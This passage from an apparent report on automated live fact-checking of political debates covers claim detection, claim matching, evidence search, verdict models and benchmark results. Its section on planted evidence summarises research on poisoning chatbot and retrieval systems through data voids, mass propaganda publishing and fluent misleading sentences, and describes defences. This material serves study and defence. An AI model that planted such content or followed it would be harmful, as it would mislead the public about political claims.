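The second row uses the rates that Amatya and colleagues measured for the uncorrected Gemma 3 4B on the 2016 debates. The third row shows a cautious setting that would miss 40 claims but would suit a broadcaster that puts flagged claims straight on screen.

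Precision depends on the share of sentences worth checking as well as on the classifier. If half of the 1,000 sentences were worth checking, the classifier in the first row would make 450 good flags and 50 wasted ones, and its precision would be 90%. Hyben and colleagues balanced their test data this way to compare models fairly, and 38 of the 100 sentences in LiveFC's test were check-worthy. Results from such tests overstate how useful the flags will be in a debate. Precision falls further when editors are stricter. PolitiFact picked about 5% of the sentences in the 2016 general-election debates, and by that standard more than two thirds of the same classifier's flags would be wasted.

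### Full Fact's monitoring tools

Full Fact faces the same problem every day with far more text. Its tools collect text from newspapers, television, radio, online video, social media and Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament. On a typical weekday this comes to about a third of a million sentences. If a classifier wrongly flagged 2% of them, staff would have more than 6,000 useless flags to read.

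The software narrows down the statements in stages. A classifier built on Google's language model BERT labels each claim by type, such as a quantity or a cause, and removes types that nobody can check yet, including predictions. Full Fact says this cuts hundreds of thousands of sentences to tens of thousands. Another model sorts articles into 17 topics, such as health and education. The software also identifies who is making each claim and scores how likely it is to be worth checking. Each morning, staff see the highest-scoring claims grouped by topic, so they can start at the top and stop when they run out of time.

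Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025) describes a misreported study on prostate cancer screening. After the software flagged it, a staff member contacted the researcher responsible, who corrected the report and prompted a newspaper to correct its coverage too. For long health videos, Full Fact has begun asking generative models to find passages that make specific claims, give advice or use emotive language, but staff never ask these models whether a claim is true. In a two-hour podcast, the software located the section with serious vaccine misinformation.

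A ranked list works less well during a live programme, because nobody knows which sentences will rank highest until the programme ends. *Towards Automated Factchecking* (Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues, 2018) gives this as a reason for building Full Fact's early claim detector to make a yes-or-no decision on each sentence instead. Alerts for repeated claims don't have this problem, because a person decided that the claim mattered when they first checked it.

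To produce the alerts, the software turns each new sentence and each recently checked claim into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for close pairs. Alone, this method often confused one person or place with another, so a sentence about homes in Wales could match a check on homes in Scotland. Full Fact therefore added a component that recognizes names and trained another model to predict whether two sentences match. During a debate or Prime Minister's Questions, the same alerts run on the live transcript.

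### Who decides what is worth checking

News organisations rarely choose the same claims to check. Gencheva and colleagues compared how nine outlets, including CNN, PolitiFact and The New York Times, covered the four general-election debates of 2016. At least one outlet picked 880 of the 5,415 sentences. Only one outlet picked 492 of those, and all nine picked the same sentence just once. NPR picked 371 sentences and The Washington Post 95. The outlets followed their own editorial lines and weren't trying to be exhaustive, so low agreement doesn't show that any of them chose badly. However, a classifier trained on one outlet's choices learns that outlet's preferences.

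Critics of fact-checkers often object more to the choice of claims than to the verdicts, and they have some justification. Suppose two parties each make 40 checkable claims, 10 of which are false. A newsroom checks 20 claims from each party, including all 10 of the first party's false claims but only 4 of the second's. Every verdict is correct, but in the published checks the first party is wrong half the time and the second a fifth of the time.

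Arslan and colleagues argue that automatic scoring reduces this risk, because a classifier applies one standard to every speaker. They also used many trained coders and over 50 years of debates, to avoid copying the preferences of a single organisation or the issues of a single election. This only partly addresses the risk, because the classifier's standard still comes from its coders. Of the 101 coders whose labels they relied on most, 86 were students, and coders qualified by agreeing with three experts on test sentences. A classifier could also favour one side without using party names. If it learned that numbers make a claim check-worthy, it would more often flag a candidate who quotes statistics than one who tells stories.

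Konstantinovskiy and colleagues trained Full Fact's early claim detector to recognize checkable claims and left fact-checkers to judge which ones mattered. They dropped a label for trivial claims because coders could disagree for political reasons about a sentence such as "The NHS is there for everyone". Full Fact's current tools score importance, which is hard to avoid with a third of a million sentences a day, but a person still chooses what to investigate.

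Software makes selection easier to audit. A newsroom could publish every claim its system flagged, with a short reason for each one that editors dropped, so that a party that felt singled out could check the list. Similar totals for each side, such as LiveFC's 352 claims for Trump and 339 for Biden, aren't enough to show that the selection was fair, because a candidate who makes twice as many factual statements ought to have about twice as many entries.

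## Finding evidence while the event continues

After selecting a claim, a newsroom or its software can quickly look for evidence by finding published fact-checks of the same claim, known as claim matching, or by searching other material, such as official statistics and news reports. Claim matching can take seconds to find a verdict that took a journalist hours to reach, but it works only when a politician repeats something journalists have already checked. A fresh search can cover new claims, but nobody has vetted what it finds.

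### Squash and the problem of matching

Duke University's Squash relied entirely on claim matching. Google Cloud transcribed the audio of a speech or debate, ClaimBuster picked out the sentences that looked worth checking, and Squash compared them with a database of published fact-checks. If one matched, a summary of it appeared on screen. Adair reports that the system worked so fast that his team had to slow down the video.

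Some of the errors began in the transcript. At the 2020 Democratic convention, former Iowa governor Tom Vilsack said that a powerful storm had "swept through Iowa", but the transcript had "Armpit sweat through".

Other errors came from the matching. In the first test, Squash linked a sentence by Donald Trump about men walking on the moon to a Washington Post fact-check about the bureaucracy of getting a road permit, because both contained the word "years". Most of the team's tests used off-the-shelf search engines, which the team believed often gave too much weight to a single word or number. For the same reason, the minister's "two hundred thousand homes" could bring up a check on two hundred thousand jobs. Christopher Guess, the lead technologist, tried sorting claims and fact-checks by subject, so that the software would compare a claim about guns only with checks about guns. He found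 the approach promising but didn't get to try it at scale.

Software that compares meanings, as Full Fact's does, avoids the moon-and-permit error but can make others. Suppose that two years ago the minister also said "We built two hundred thousand homes last year", and a journalist found it false. The old check would match the new claim almost perfectly in wording and meaning, but it would be about a different year. Replacing "last year" with the actual year before searching reduces this risk, provided the software also compares dates.

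Duke responded to bad matches with Gardener, a tool that had a person review the software's matches before they reached the screen. Poynter, an American journalism institute, reported in 2020 that Gardener offered the reviewer three possible fact-checks for each claim, and the reviewer could choose one or reject them all. Guess later said the team kept a human in the process because political fact-checking needs more accurate matching than machine learning usually achieves. An accuracy of 90% counts as excellent in machine learning, he said, but in politics one wrong match in ten "fuels the flames even further" (quoted in Poynter, 2021).

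Gardener could not help when there were no matches to choose from. During a press conference by Joe Biden, Squash found only two matches in more than an hour. The ClaimReview database held about 60,000 claims in 2020, and Guess estimated that only a third were relevant to American politics. The range of subjects they covered also mattered, since a hundred checks on capital gains tax are useless when the candidates are discussing housing.

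Squash did best at national debates and party conventions, where PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and The Washington Post had already checked the candidates many times. Adair's team never used it for state and local events because too few checks existed. They estimated that it needed dozens of checks on each candidate across many topics. Verum Signal's 25 state debates in the autumn of 2026, with two candidates each, would have involved about 50 candidates. At 36 checks per candidate, claim matching would have needed 1,800 published fact-checks before the season began.

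### ClaimReview and the supply of checks

ClaimReview, the tagging system behind Squash's database, is a short piece of code that fact-checkers add to their articles. It records the claim, who made it and the rating in a standard form, so software doesn't have to work these out from the text. Publishers had tagged more than 250,000 fact-checks by July 2025, according to Poynter (2025). For ten years Google used the tags to display the claim and the fact-checker's conclusion in its search results. Users in the European Union saw such results more than 120 million times in six months of 2024, according to Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025).

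In June 2025, Google announced that it would stop displaying the conclusions of fact-checks in search results because it had found that people didn't commonly use the feature (Google, 2025). Fact-checks now appear as ordinary results. In September, Google also removed ClaimReview from the tools that publishers used to test their tags and see how they performed.

Claim matching still works. The tags remain in the articles, and Google's *Fact Check Tools API* describes a service that lets other software search published fact-checks. The greater risk is that publishers will stop adding tags now that Google no longer displays tagged articles more prominently. Adair has urged them to continue, partly so that technology companies aren't the only ones with a database of fact-checks.

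The supply of new checks is shrinking. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten projects started in 2025 and more than 30 stopped. The Washington Post, one of Squash's three main sources, dropped its Fact Checker column after Glenn Kessler left in July 2025, so any successor to Squash could not draw new checks from that column.

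In the latest count, *2025 census*, Ryan (2025) found about 38,000 articles tagged with ClaimReview in the first five months of 2025, 6% fewer than in the same months of 2024. The archive is therefore growing more slowly. New checks matter most for live matching because politicians' claims change.

Lack of money is the main reason for expecting further decline. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 76% of organisations described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis. PressOne.PH's *State of the Fact-Checkers* reports that, in the same survey, 38.3% had cut full-time staff in 2025 and the share covering climate science fell from 75.2% to 55.5%. Coverage narrowed in every topic the survey tracked, the opposite of what Guess said matching needed.

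### Turning a claim into searches

When no published check fits a claim, a system has to find evidence itself. Pasting the claim into a search engine tends to find pages that share its words rather than pages that settle it. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (Venktesh V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025) gives the example of a claim that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, broke election rules by addressing a rally in Howrah on 6 April 2021. A search for those words would find reports of the rally, which did take place. But the rules forbid campaigning only in the 48 hours before a vote, and Howrah voted on 10 April. Settling the claim therefore takes separate searches for the date of the vote and the length of the campaigning ban.

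LiveFC has Mistral-7b, the language model that also rewrites the claims, break each claim into questions. The instructions require a fixed number of questions that cover every aspect of the claim without mentioning it. They include an example about a politician suspended from one party for belonging to another. The first question is whether the party suspended him, and the second is why. Because the second question is open-ended, a search can turn up a reason other than the one claimed.

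LiveFC then searches Google, Bing, Wikipedia, You.com and Semantic Scholar, which covers 212 million academic articles. It also searches FactiSearch, Factiverse's own archive of 280,000 fact-checks, so it combines claim matching with fresh search. If each claim produced three questions and each question went to all six sources, one claim would need 18 searches. At the rate LiveFC found claims in the 2024 presidential debate, that would be nearly 140 searches a minute. Software can run the searches in parallel, but running that many costs money.

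The next step removes duplicates by comparing web addresses, titles and approximate content. A cross-encoder, a neural network that reads a query and a passage together and scores the passage's relevance, then ranks what remains. Most large-scale search uses the faster method behind Full Fact's alerts, which compares lists of numbers that summarise each text. Computers can prepare these lists for millions of passages in advance, but only without taking the query into account. A cross-encoder can more easily distinguish "the last government completed 210,000 homes" from "the last government promised 210,000 homes", but it has to run once for every passage, so it suits a shortlist better than the whole web.

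A system also has to combine the results from several questions. Venktesh V and colleagues compared ways of doing this and got the best results by putting each query's relevance scores on a common scale, then giving each document its highest score for any query. Adding up the scores worked less well, perhaps because a document such as a table of past housing totals may answer one question perfectly and be irrelevant to the rest.

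For the minister's sentence, the searches might look like this. The figures are invented.

| Question | Search | Best source | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many homes did builders complete in England in the last financial year? | England homes completed financial year official statistics | National housing statistics | 198,000 |
| What was the highest yearly total under the previous government? | England housing completions by year | Historical table in the same statistics | 210,000 in the best year |
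| What does the government count as a new home? | England housing figures new build conversions definition | Notes to the statistics | Completed new buildings only |
| Has anyone checked a similar claim? | Archive of fact-checks | A check from two years ago | A similar claim about a different year |

The second search finds the evidence against the minister's comparison, which a search for the original sentence might have missed. The old fact-check can't settle either claim, but it probably links to the right statistics. Full Fact's staff take a similar shortcut when they give a snap verdict on a new claim. They can usually do so because they already know where to find the data, such as at the Office for National Statistics or NHS England.

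Search results can also misrepresent the pages they link to. Full Fact's *Google Search is vandalising the internet* describes how Google's result for a Full Fact article about the size of the "Unite the Kingdom" march showed text from deep within the article, which made it seem that the march was about the Iraq war and that more than a million people had attended. Software that reads only the short extracts in search results would take this as evidence. Opening the page takes longer but avoids the error.

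The only published evaluation of LiveFC's evidence in a debate was small. Three people with a background in automated fact-checking rated the evidence for 20 claims from the 2024 debate on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings averaged 3.46 for completeness and 3.60 for usefulness, but varied widely. An editor could start from such evidence but would often need to look for more.

### What takes longer than a debate

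Some evidence isn't on the web in a usable form. In her speech to the Conservative party conference in October 2022, Liz Truss said she was the first British prime minister to have gone to a comprehensive school, a state school that doesn't select pupils by ability. Nobody had a check ready, so one of Full Fact's fact-checkers immediately started contacting the old schools of former prime ministers.

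Full Fact's *Liz Truss’s 2022 Conservative party conference speech* (2022), published the same day, found that Truss was incorrect to claim she was the first prime minister to have attended a comprehensive school. Theresa May's official biography said that she had attended one. Her school was a selective grammar school when she arrived at 13 and became a comprehensive in 1971. A school spokesperson confirmed that she stayed until the end of sixth form. Gordon Brown's old school is also a comprehensive now, but Full Fact had not yet been able to verify whether it was one when he attended.

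A good search system could have found May's biography in seconds, and one counterexample is enough to refute a claim to be first. Supporting the claim would have been much harder, because it would have meant checking the school history of every earlier prime minister. When the record is incomplete, as with Brown, or a minister quotes a figure that the department hasn't published yet, somebody has to ask and wait for an answer. During the broadcast, all a system can accurately report in such cases is that it doesn't have enough evidence.

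### Planted evidence

A cross-encoder measures relevance rather than reliability, so a false page written to answer the question exactly can rank first. This happens most easily when little else exists on the subject, a situation researchers call a data void. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, created 56 data voids and published one web page to fill each. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the subjects. The planted content appeared in 31% of the answers, and in 42% when the page was on an established site or the researchers had submitted it to search engines. The chatbots attached a warning to only 26.8% of the planted content they used or cited, and asking sceptical questions helped only slightly.

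Breaking news creates data voids too. After the mass shooting at Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017, false claims blaming left-wing groups appeared online before official information did, and searches for the town's name returned them. A debate can also create a data void when a candidate mentions an obscure report or coins a phrase. Guerra and colleagues tested only questions that contained the planted terms, so a system should be safer if it also searches in neutral words. For example, when a candidate mentions a drug by its brand name, the system could also search for the side effects of its ingredients.

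States also plant content on a much larger scale. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the pro-Russian Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into the training data of language models rather than to reach human readers. The paper cites an audit by Sadeghi and Blachez, who found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false narratives in about a third of their responses. Guerra and colleagues cite other researchers who linked the Kremlin sites in chatbot answers to data voids, topics with few reliable sources, rather than to the number of articles. If that is right, a live checker faces little risk on a well-covered question such as inflation, and more on an obscure claim about, say, a Ukrainian village.

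TildeOpen's developers responded by excluding propaganda domains, including sites under EU sanctions, from the model's training data. A live system could apply the same list to its search results. RealTiCheck, the system for recent claims, became more accurate when it filtered its sources. But a blocklist can't cover a site set up last week. A list of approved sources would exclude that site, but it would also exclude the local newspaper that first reported a real story.

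Planted text can read naturally and still mislead a fact-checking system. For *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) had a language model write five fluent but misleading sentences about each training claim in two research collections. The sentences supported false claims, contradicted true ones and pushed those in between towards a definite verdict. For the true claim that Amazon had asked the public for donations to pay sick leave to contractors during the pandemic, the model wrote that "official company statements" confirmed the opposite. The planted sentences made up only 3.1% of one collection and 7.4% of the other, but in the worst case they took 35% of the places among the top search results. The verdict model's F1 score fell by as much as 46.9%, from 0.28 to 0.15, on a difficult task with six labels, and by between 1% and 15% on the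 collection with three labels. The researchers planted the sentences only in the evidence used to train the verdict model, so these figures measure the effect of corrupted training data, and the effect on a live search could be larger or smaller.

Their proposed defence, GLAD, looks for sentences that don't fit with the rest of the search results. One of its two tests measures how similar each sentence is, on average, to the others:

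coherence of sentence i = (1/(k − 1)) × Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), over every other sentence j

Here k is the number of sentences found, vᵢ is the list of numbers that represents sentence i, and cos measures how close two such lists are. Suppose a search finds three genuine sentences and one planted one. The genuine sentences have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.5 to the planted one. Each genuine sentence has an average similarity of 0.70 to the others, while the planted one averages 0.50 and so looks the most suspicious. The other test groups the sentences by vocabulary and treats the largest group as genuine.

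GLAD removed 70–86% of the planted sentences, compared with 27–38% for RAGDefender, an earlier defence. But GLAD keeps 10 of every 20 sentences, so a filter that chose at random would remove about half of the planted ones. Both of GLAD's tests rely on most of the search results being genuine. If three of the four sentences in the example were planted, the genuine one would average 0.50, and the filter would drop it first. GLAD is therefore weakest in a data void, where planted pages may be the only results.

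### Pages that repeat the claim

A search can return bad evidence even when no one has planted any. Live blogs and news sites will report the minister's boast within minutes, and a search is likely to return those pages because they closely match the claim's wording and search engines tend to favour recent pages. LiveFC reaches its verdict by a majority vote among pieces of evidence, so if the software counted four reports of the boast as support, they would outvote the one historical table showing that the previous government did better. Removing duplicates catches copied articles but not four journalists' own versions of the same press release.

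To check a minister's claim, it helps to search for a question such as "What was the highest yearly total under the previous government?" instead of the claim itself, because a live blog quoting the minister is a poor answer to that question. A system can also exclude pages published after the minister spoke. This doesn't exclude the department's press release from the day before, so an editor still has to trace a figure to its origin and count all the reports that rely on one press release as a single source.

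### Tests that contain the answer

Pages published later cause a different problem when researchers test these systems on old claims. If the search results include a fact-checker's article about the claim, the software can copy the verdict instead of working it out. Later news reports can also give away the answer. Neither source exists when a politician makes a new claim, so the test score will be too high.

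Venktesh V and colleagues built QuanTemp++, a collection of about 15,000 numerical claims. To keep out existing fact-checks and later information, they removed results from more than 150 fact-checking sites and told the search engine to return only pages from before each claim. Date filters like this often let later information through. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's filter on 393 questions about events whose outcome is now known. For 71% of the questions, at least one returned page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41% a page gave the answer outright. The figures for DuckDuckGo's filter were 81% and 55%. One cause is that websites update old pages without changing their dates.

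Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured how much such leaks raise scores. On AVeriTeC, a widely used collection of real claims, a language model was right 78.2% of the time with evidence from before the claim and 84.4% with later evidence included. They attribute 3.1 points of the gain to hindsight in the strict sense. Much of the rest arose because many pages lacked a usable date, which left the dated evidence sparser. On QuanTemp++ the difference was negligible, and only 4.1% of the evidence appeared to be later than the claim. But many of those dates came from web addresses and search results, so they would not show that someone had since updated an old page.

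A language model may also have learned the outcome from its training data. Lu and Setiawan gave a model claims without evidence, then replaced the names of people, places and organisations with placeholders. The share of true claims that it identified as true fell from 42% to 13%. Hiding the names also makes a claim harder to understand, which could explain the drop, but the share rose for an older model whose training data couldn't have included the outcomes.

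Removing fact-checking sites from search results makes sense in a test but can be a mistake during a broadcast, when a published check may be the best evidence available. LiveFC filters out evidence from fact-checking sites but also searches an archive of fact-checks, and Venktesh and Setty don't explain how the two steps work together. For tests, *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* recommends using stored copies of the web from a known date. Researchers can also test on claims too new for anyone to have written about the outcome, as RealTiCheck's developers did with claims less than 24 hours old.

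## Reaching a verdict and measuring how often it is right

Once a system has evidence, it has to decide what the evidence shows about the claim. LiveFC has a model judge each passage separately and then combines the judgments by vote. Most newer systems give one language model all the evidence at once, and some let the model search again before it answers.

### Judging each passage and counting votes

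Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. In fact-checking, the first text is a passage of evidence and the second is the claim. A passage reporting 198,000 completed homes contradicts a claim that 300,000 were completed and is irrelevant to a claim about hospitals.

Venktesh and Setty trained LiveFC's model on Factiverse's archive of fact-checks and three research collections, including FEVER, a large set of claims written from Wikipedia sentences. The model has only two labels, supported and refuted, because the researchers expected the ranking step to remove irrelevant passages. The majority label becomes the verdict, which LiveFC shows with a summary of the evidence.

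Majority voting across passages can make up for a model that often mislabels them. If the model labels each passage correctly 70% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over three passages is right about 78% of the time, and over five about 84%. Errors on passages that repeat the same press release aren't independent, so the extra votes add almost nothing.

Suppose a search on the minister's sentence returns three passages, with the same invented figures as before.

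| Passage | "Builders completed 200,000 homes last year" | "That was more than in any year under the previous government" |
|---|---|---|
| Official statistics: 198,000 last year | Supports it, allowing for rounding | Can't settle it alone |
| Historical table: 210,000 in the best year | Irrelevant | Can't settle it alone |
| Live blog quoting the minister | Only repeats it | Only repeats it |

The first claim is about right. The second is false, because 198,000 is less than 210,000. A model that reads one passage at a time never has both numbers, so with only two labels it must guess on each official passage. It may also count the live blog as support, so the vote could come out true or false.

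If the software leaves the minister's sentence whole, the historical table refutes it, because the sentence includes the figure of 200,000. But LiveFC would mark the whole sentence as disputed, and viewers wouldn't learn that the total was about right. Venktesh and Setty plan to add a label for claims that are partly true.

AVeriTeC, the collection of real claims that Lu and Setiawan used to measure hindsight, already has a label for conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. In *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) give the example of Morgan Griffith's 2020 claim that the United States had reduced greenhouse emissions in previous years. Emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018.

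### Thresholds and the RealTiCheck study

A majority vote is one case of a more general rule, which calls a claim supported if

s / n ≥ θ

where n is the number of passages, s is the number that support the claim and θ is a threshold that the developer chooses. Majority voting sets θ at about one half. If three of eight passages support a claim, it counts as supported at a threshold of 25% but not at 50% or 75%.

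Arya and colleagues, who built RealTiCheck, compared these rules and were surprised to find that majority voting was often worse than a well-chosen threshold. One likely reason is that many articles about a new claim mention the subject without confirming the claim, so only a minority of the search results may support a true claim.

RealTiCheck reached its macro-F1 of 0.81 on existing test collections. In those tests, using only relevant documents improved macro-F1 by 14.7%, compared with 5.9% for using only mainstream news. Doing both improved it by 19.1%. A filter that admitted only news would exclude the national housing statistics, so a newsroom checking politicians would want to add official sources.

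In the six-day trial on 174 new claims, the seven professional fact-checkers used the evidence available at the time. At a strict threshold of 75%, they agreed with 88% of RealTiCheck's "supported" verdicts. At a looser, better balanced threshold of 25%, the F1 for supported claims was 0.83. On claims where the fact-checkers all agreed, the F1 reached 0.87.

This is the best published evidence on how such systems handle new claims, because the software had no existing fact-checks to copy. But RealTiCheck decides only whether the evidence supports a claim, so "not supported" covers both false claims and claims that nobody has confirmed yet. A broadcaster that wants to call a minister's statement false needs to separate the two. The study also measured agreement with professionals on the day, so the software's verdict counted as correct even if both had accepted a story that later turned out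 to be false.

### One model reading all the evidence

A language model that reads the two official passages together can compare 198,000 with 210,000. This approach is now standard in research competitions. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to check claims that combine text with images. Every team in the final round gave the model all its evidence at once.

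Models still make mistakes when they have all the evidence they need. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested 293 claims from FEVER, a harder successor to FEVER, and AVeriTeC. They first let a small open model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, search only a small store of passages that human annotators had picked out. One search found the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system was still wrong on 78 of the 293 claims, and the model had the complete evidence for 56 of those.

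One of the claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model read a passage that contradicted the claim and correctly reasoned that it was refuted, but then gave the verdict "supported". In a separate test, ten models judged a fixed set of evidence, and eight made this kind of mistake at least once.

As a safety rule for such cases, the software changed a verdict to "not enough information" when it didn't match the model's own assessment of the passages. For Labor Day, the new verdict was still wrong but less harmful. Another rule caused more trouble. If a claim contained a word such as "said" or "declared", a second check tested whether the evidence established who had said it and when. The rule also applied to a claim that a county had "declared" its first coronavirus case by a certain date, and to one that a share of revenue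 "goes to states", where "states" is a noun. On the AVeriTeC claims, the rules together reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100.

A newsroom might accept these missing verdicts, since they do less damage on air than false accusations. But the model was also too cautious without the rules. On some claims it didn't divide one stated number by another to check a percentage, which is the sort of step that checking political claims requires. Across the ten models, the share of claims with a definite answer that ended as "not enough information" ranged from 8% to 38%, and larger models did not consistently give that verdict less often.

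The system made the opposite error, giving verdicts without enough evidence, when Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the small stores with much larger ones, including all of Wikipedia. With the small stores, it had correctly withheld a verdict on 49 of the 65 Wikipedia claims that annotators had labelled as lacking enough evidence. With all of Wikipedia to search, it did so on only 14, and nearly all of its errors were definite verdicts. This is probably because the search now found pages on the right subject and the model treated them as proof. A live system will face this problem constantly, because a web search almost always returns something on the subject.

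Verdicts can also change between identical runs. The researchers ran the same system twice with the same requests and settings meant to make the output repeatable. The verdict changed for 20 of the 293 claims on the small stores and 32 on the large stores. Overall accuracy barely moved, because the changes mostly cancelled out. But a party could fairly complain if the software disputed its claim on one run and supported it on the next.

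### Searching more than once

An agent here is a language model that chooses what to search for, reads the results and searches again if needed. This is closer to how a journalist works. For the minister's comparison, it might first find last year's total, which isn't enough to check the claim, and then search for the other party's best year.

The measured gains from repeated searching are small so far. Pavlíček and colleagues compared a single search with an agent that could search up to six times. On the large stores, the agent needed 8 to 11 model calls per claim and the single search about one. The agent was right on 42% of AVeriTeC claims and the single search on 36%, but a second run of the single search gave 38%. On the two Wikipedia collections, chance could explain any advantage the agent had. With a hundred or fewer claims in each collection, the study could easily have missed an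 improvement of a few percentage points. A stronger model might also make better use of the extra searches.

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, and let it request a second round of search when it was unsure. It did so for about a quarter of the 63 AVeriTeC claims. Accuracy across all 63 rose from 38.1% to 47.6%. On 55 climate claims from social media, accuracy fell from 60.0% to 56.4%, a difference of two claims.

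*ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) reports better results from a fixed sequence of steps, in which a small model plans searches, summarises what it finds and searches again where needed. The system was right on 76.4% of AVeriTeC claims, compared with around 60% for always answering "refuted". But it searched the live web for claims that were several years old, so articles published after the claims were made may have helped it.

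Repeated searching also takes time. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), a study of document search rather than fact-checking, an agent took an average of 107 seconds per query, against 0.67 seconds for an ordinary search. In a debate with nearly eight claims a minute, speakers would make about 14 more claims before the agent finished checking the first. The software could check them in parallel, but viewers would still get each result almost two minutes late. One compromise is to show an editor a quick first verdict and let the agent keep working on the few claims that matter most.

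### How LiveFC scored

Venktesh and Setty tested LiveFC's verdict model on 38 claims from Factiverse's own system, of which 26 were true and 12 false. LiveFC judged 28 correctly (73.7%) and GPT-4 judged 24 correctly (63.2%). Answering "true" every time, without considering any evidence, would have been correct for 26 claims, so LiveFC did only slightly better than that and GPT-4 did worse.

With so few claims, the accuracy estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 85% for LiveFC and from about 47% to 77% for GPT-4. The two overlap widely, so the test doesn't establish that the smaller model is better. GPT-4 was also at a disadvantage because its instructions allowed it to answer only A or B, so it couldn't reason through the evidence first.

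LiveFC's macro-F1 of 0.708 is more encouraging, since always answering "true" would score only 0.41. The two published scores together fit just one breakdown:

| | LiveFC marked it supported | LiveFC marked it refuted |
|---|---|---|
| 26 true claims | 20 | 6 |
| 12 false claims | 4 | 8 |

The model therefore found two thirds of the false claims, but 6 of its 14 "refuted" verdicts were on true claims. An editor who put all 14 on screen would have wrongly accused the speaker 43% of the time.

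In the second test, Venktesh and Setty compared LiveFC's verdicts on the 2024 presidential debate with PolitiFact's. LiveFC had flagged all 30 of the claims that PolitiFact checked. The weighted F1 was 87.26 out of 100 and the macro-F1 was 83.92, which means roughly 26 of the 30 verdicts agreed. With only 30 claims, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 95%. PolitiFact has intermediate ratings such as "Half True", and the paper doesn't explain how these were converted to "supported" or "refuted". LiveFC's archive of fact-checks may also have contained earlier verdicts on some of the same claims, because politicians repeat themselves.

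LiveFC marked 316 claims as supported and 375 as disputed, but the debate test scored only the 30 that PolitiFact had also checked, less than a twentieth of the total. The researchers had also removed an unreported number of false positives by hand. The 30 scored claims were probably among the easier ones to find evidence on, because PolitiFact selects claims that it can check and that many people have discussed. The debate test shows that LiveFC usually agrees with professionals on prominent claims. The only evidence of its accuracy on the other 661 is the test on 38 claims.

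### What speed costs

The clearest evidence about speed comes from the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, which limited each system to an average of one minute per claim on a single graphics processor with 23 gigabytes of memory, using only models that could run on that machine. Akhtar and colleagues ran all the entries themselves on 1,000 new claims. A verdict counted as correct only if the system had also found more than half of the facts in the human annotators' evidence, so the scores are much lower than they would be if only the verdict counted.

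| Team | Seconds per claim | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CTU AIC | 53.67 | 33.17% |
| HUMANE | 29.19 | 27.07% |
| Yellow Flash | 31.71 | 25.27% |
| FZIGOT | 18.50 | 24.40% |
| EFC | 7.01 | 20.47% |
| Checkmate | 22.73 | 20.43% |
| Organisers' baseline | 33.88 | 20.23% |
| OldJoe | 48.57 | 15.17% |

The slowest system won, but the second slowest came last, so taking longer doesn't by itself make a system more accurate. CTU AIC, the winner, used its minute to run the largest model and the longest input that would fit on the processor. EFC took about an eighth of the time and reached about three fifths of the winning score, partly by using a quick similarity measure instead of a language model to pick out claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence.

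At LiveFC's rate of 7.7 claims a minute, CTU AIC's system would need seven machines to keep up with a debate, while one would be just enough for EFC's. Real delays would probably be longer. The organisers let teams run all 1,000 claims through one step before starting the next, which avoids loading and unloading models for each claim. They also supplied about 1,000 web addresses per claim, including the pages that human annotators had used, whereas a live system has to find those pages itself. When the organisers tried this on 20 claims, searching for the claim alone found complete evidence for 6. Their full list of queries, some of which drew on the annotators' questions and answers, found it for 19.

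The 30-point drop in the winning score between the 2024 and 2025 competitions doesn't measure the effect of the one-minute limit, because the organisers also changed the test claims and the way they scored evidence. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a winning score of 63% for 2024, when there was no one-minute limit and teams could use large commercial models. The 2025 winner scored 33%. When the organisers put GPT-4o into the 2025 winner's system without adjusting anything else, the score fell to 26.9%.

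The 2026 successor, on claims with images, again allowed commercial models. The winning team used Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored 54.55%, while a team that used the newer GPT-5.1 scored 34.66%. Cao and colleagues attribute much of the difference between teams to how they searched. The winner noticed that many pages in the supplied store were empty or contained only menus and cookie notices, and fetched them again with better software.

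Nearly all systems struggled with some types of claim. In 2025 the average score was 0.16 on numerical claims and 0.30 on claims about events. The low numerical score is a problem for checking debates, where politicians often quote figures. No system scored above 0.1 on claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence. Human evaluators read a sample of the evidence the systems had found. When the evaluators judged the evidence to be conflicting, the systems had called the claim refuted about two thirds of the time. The systems would often do the same with a sentence like the minister's, which is half right and half wrong.

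### What current models can do

Results from 2026 range from below 40% to above 90%, mostly because of the evidence the models had. Usmanova and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 63 AVeriTeC claims and the same instructions under three conditions:

| Evidence | AVeriTeC claims | Climate claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Found by simple keyword search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Chosen by human annotators | 87.3% | 70.9% |

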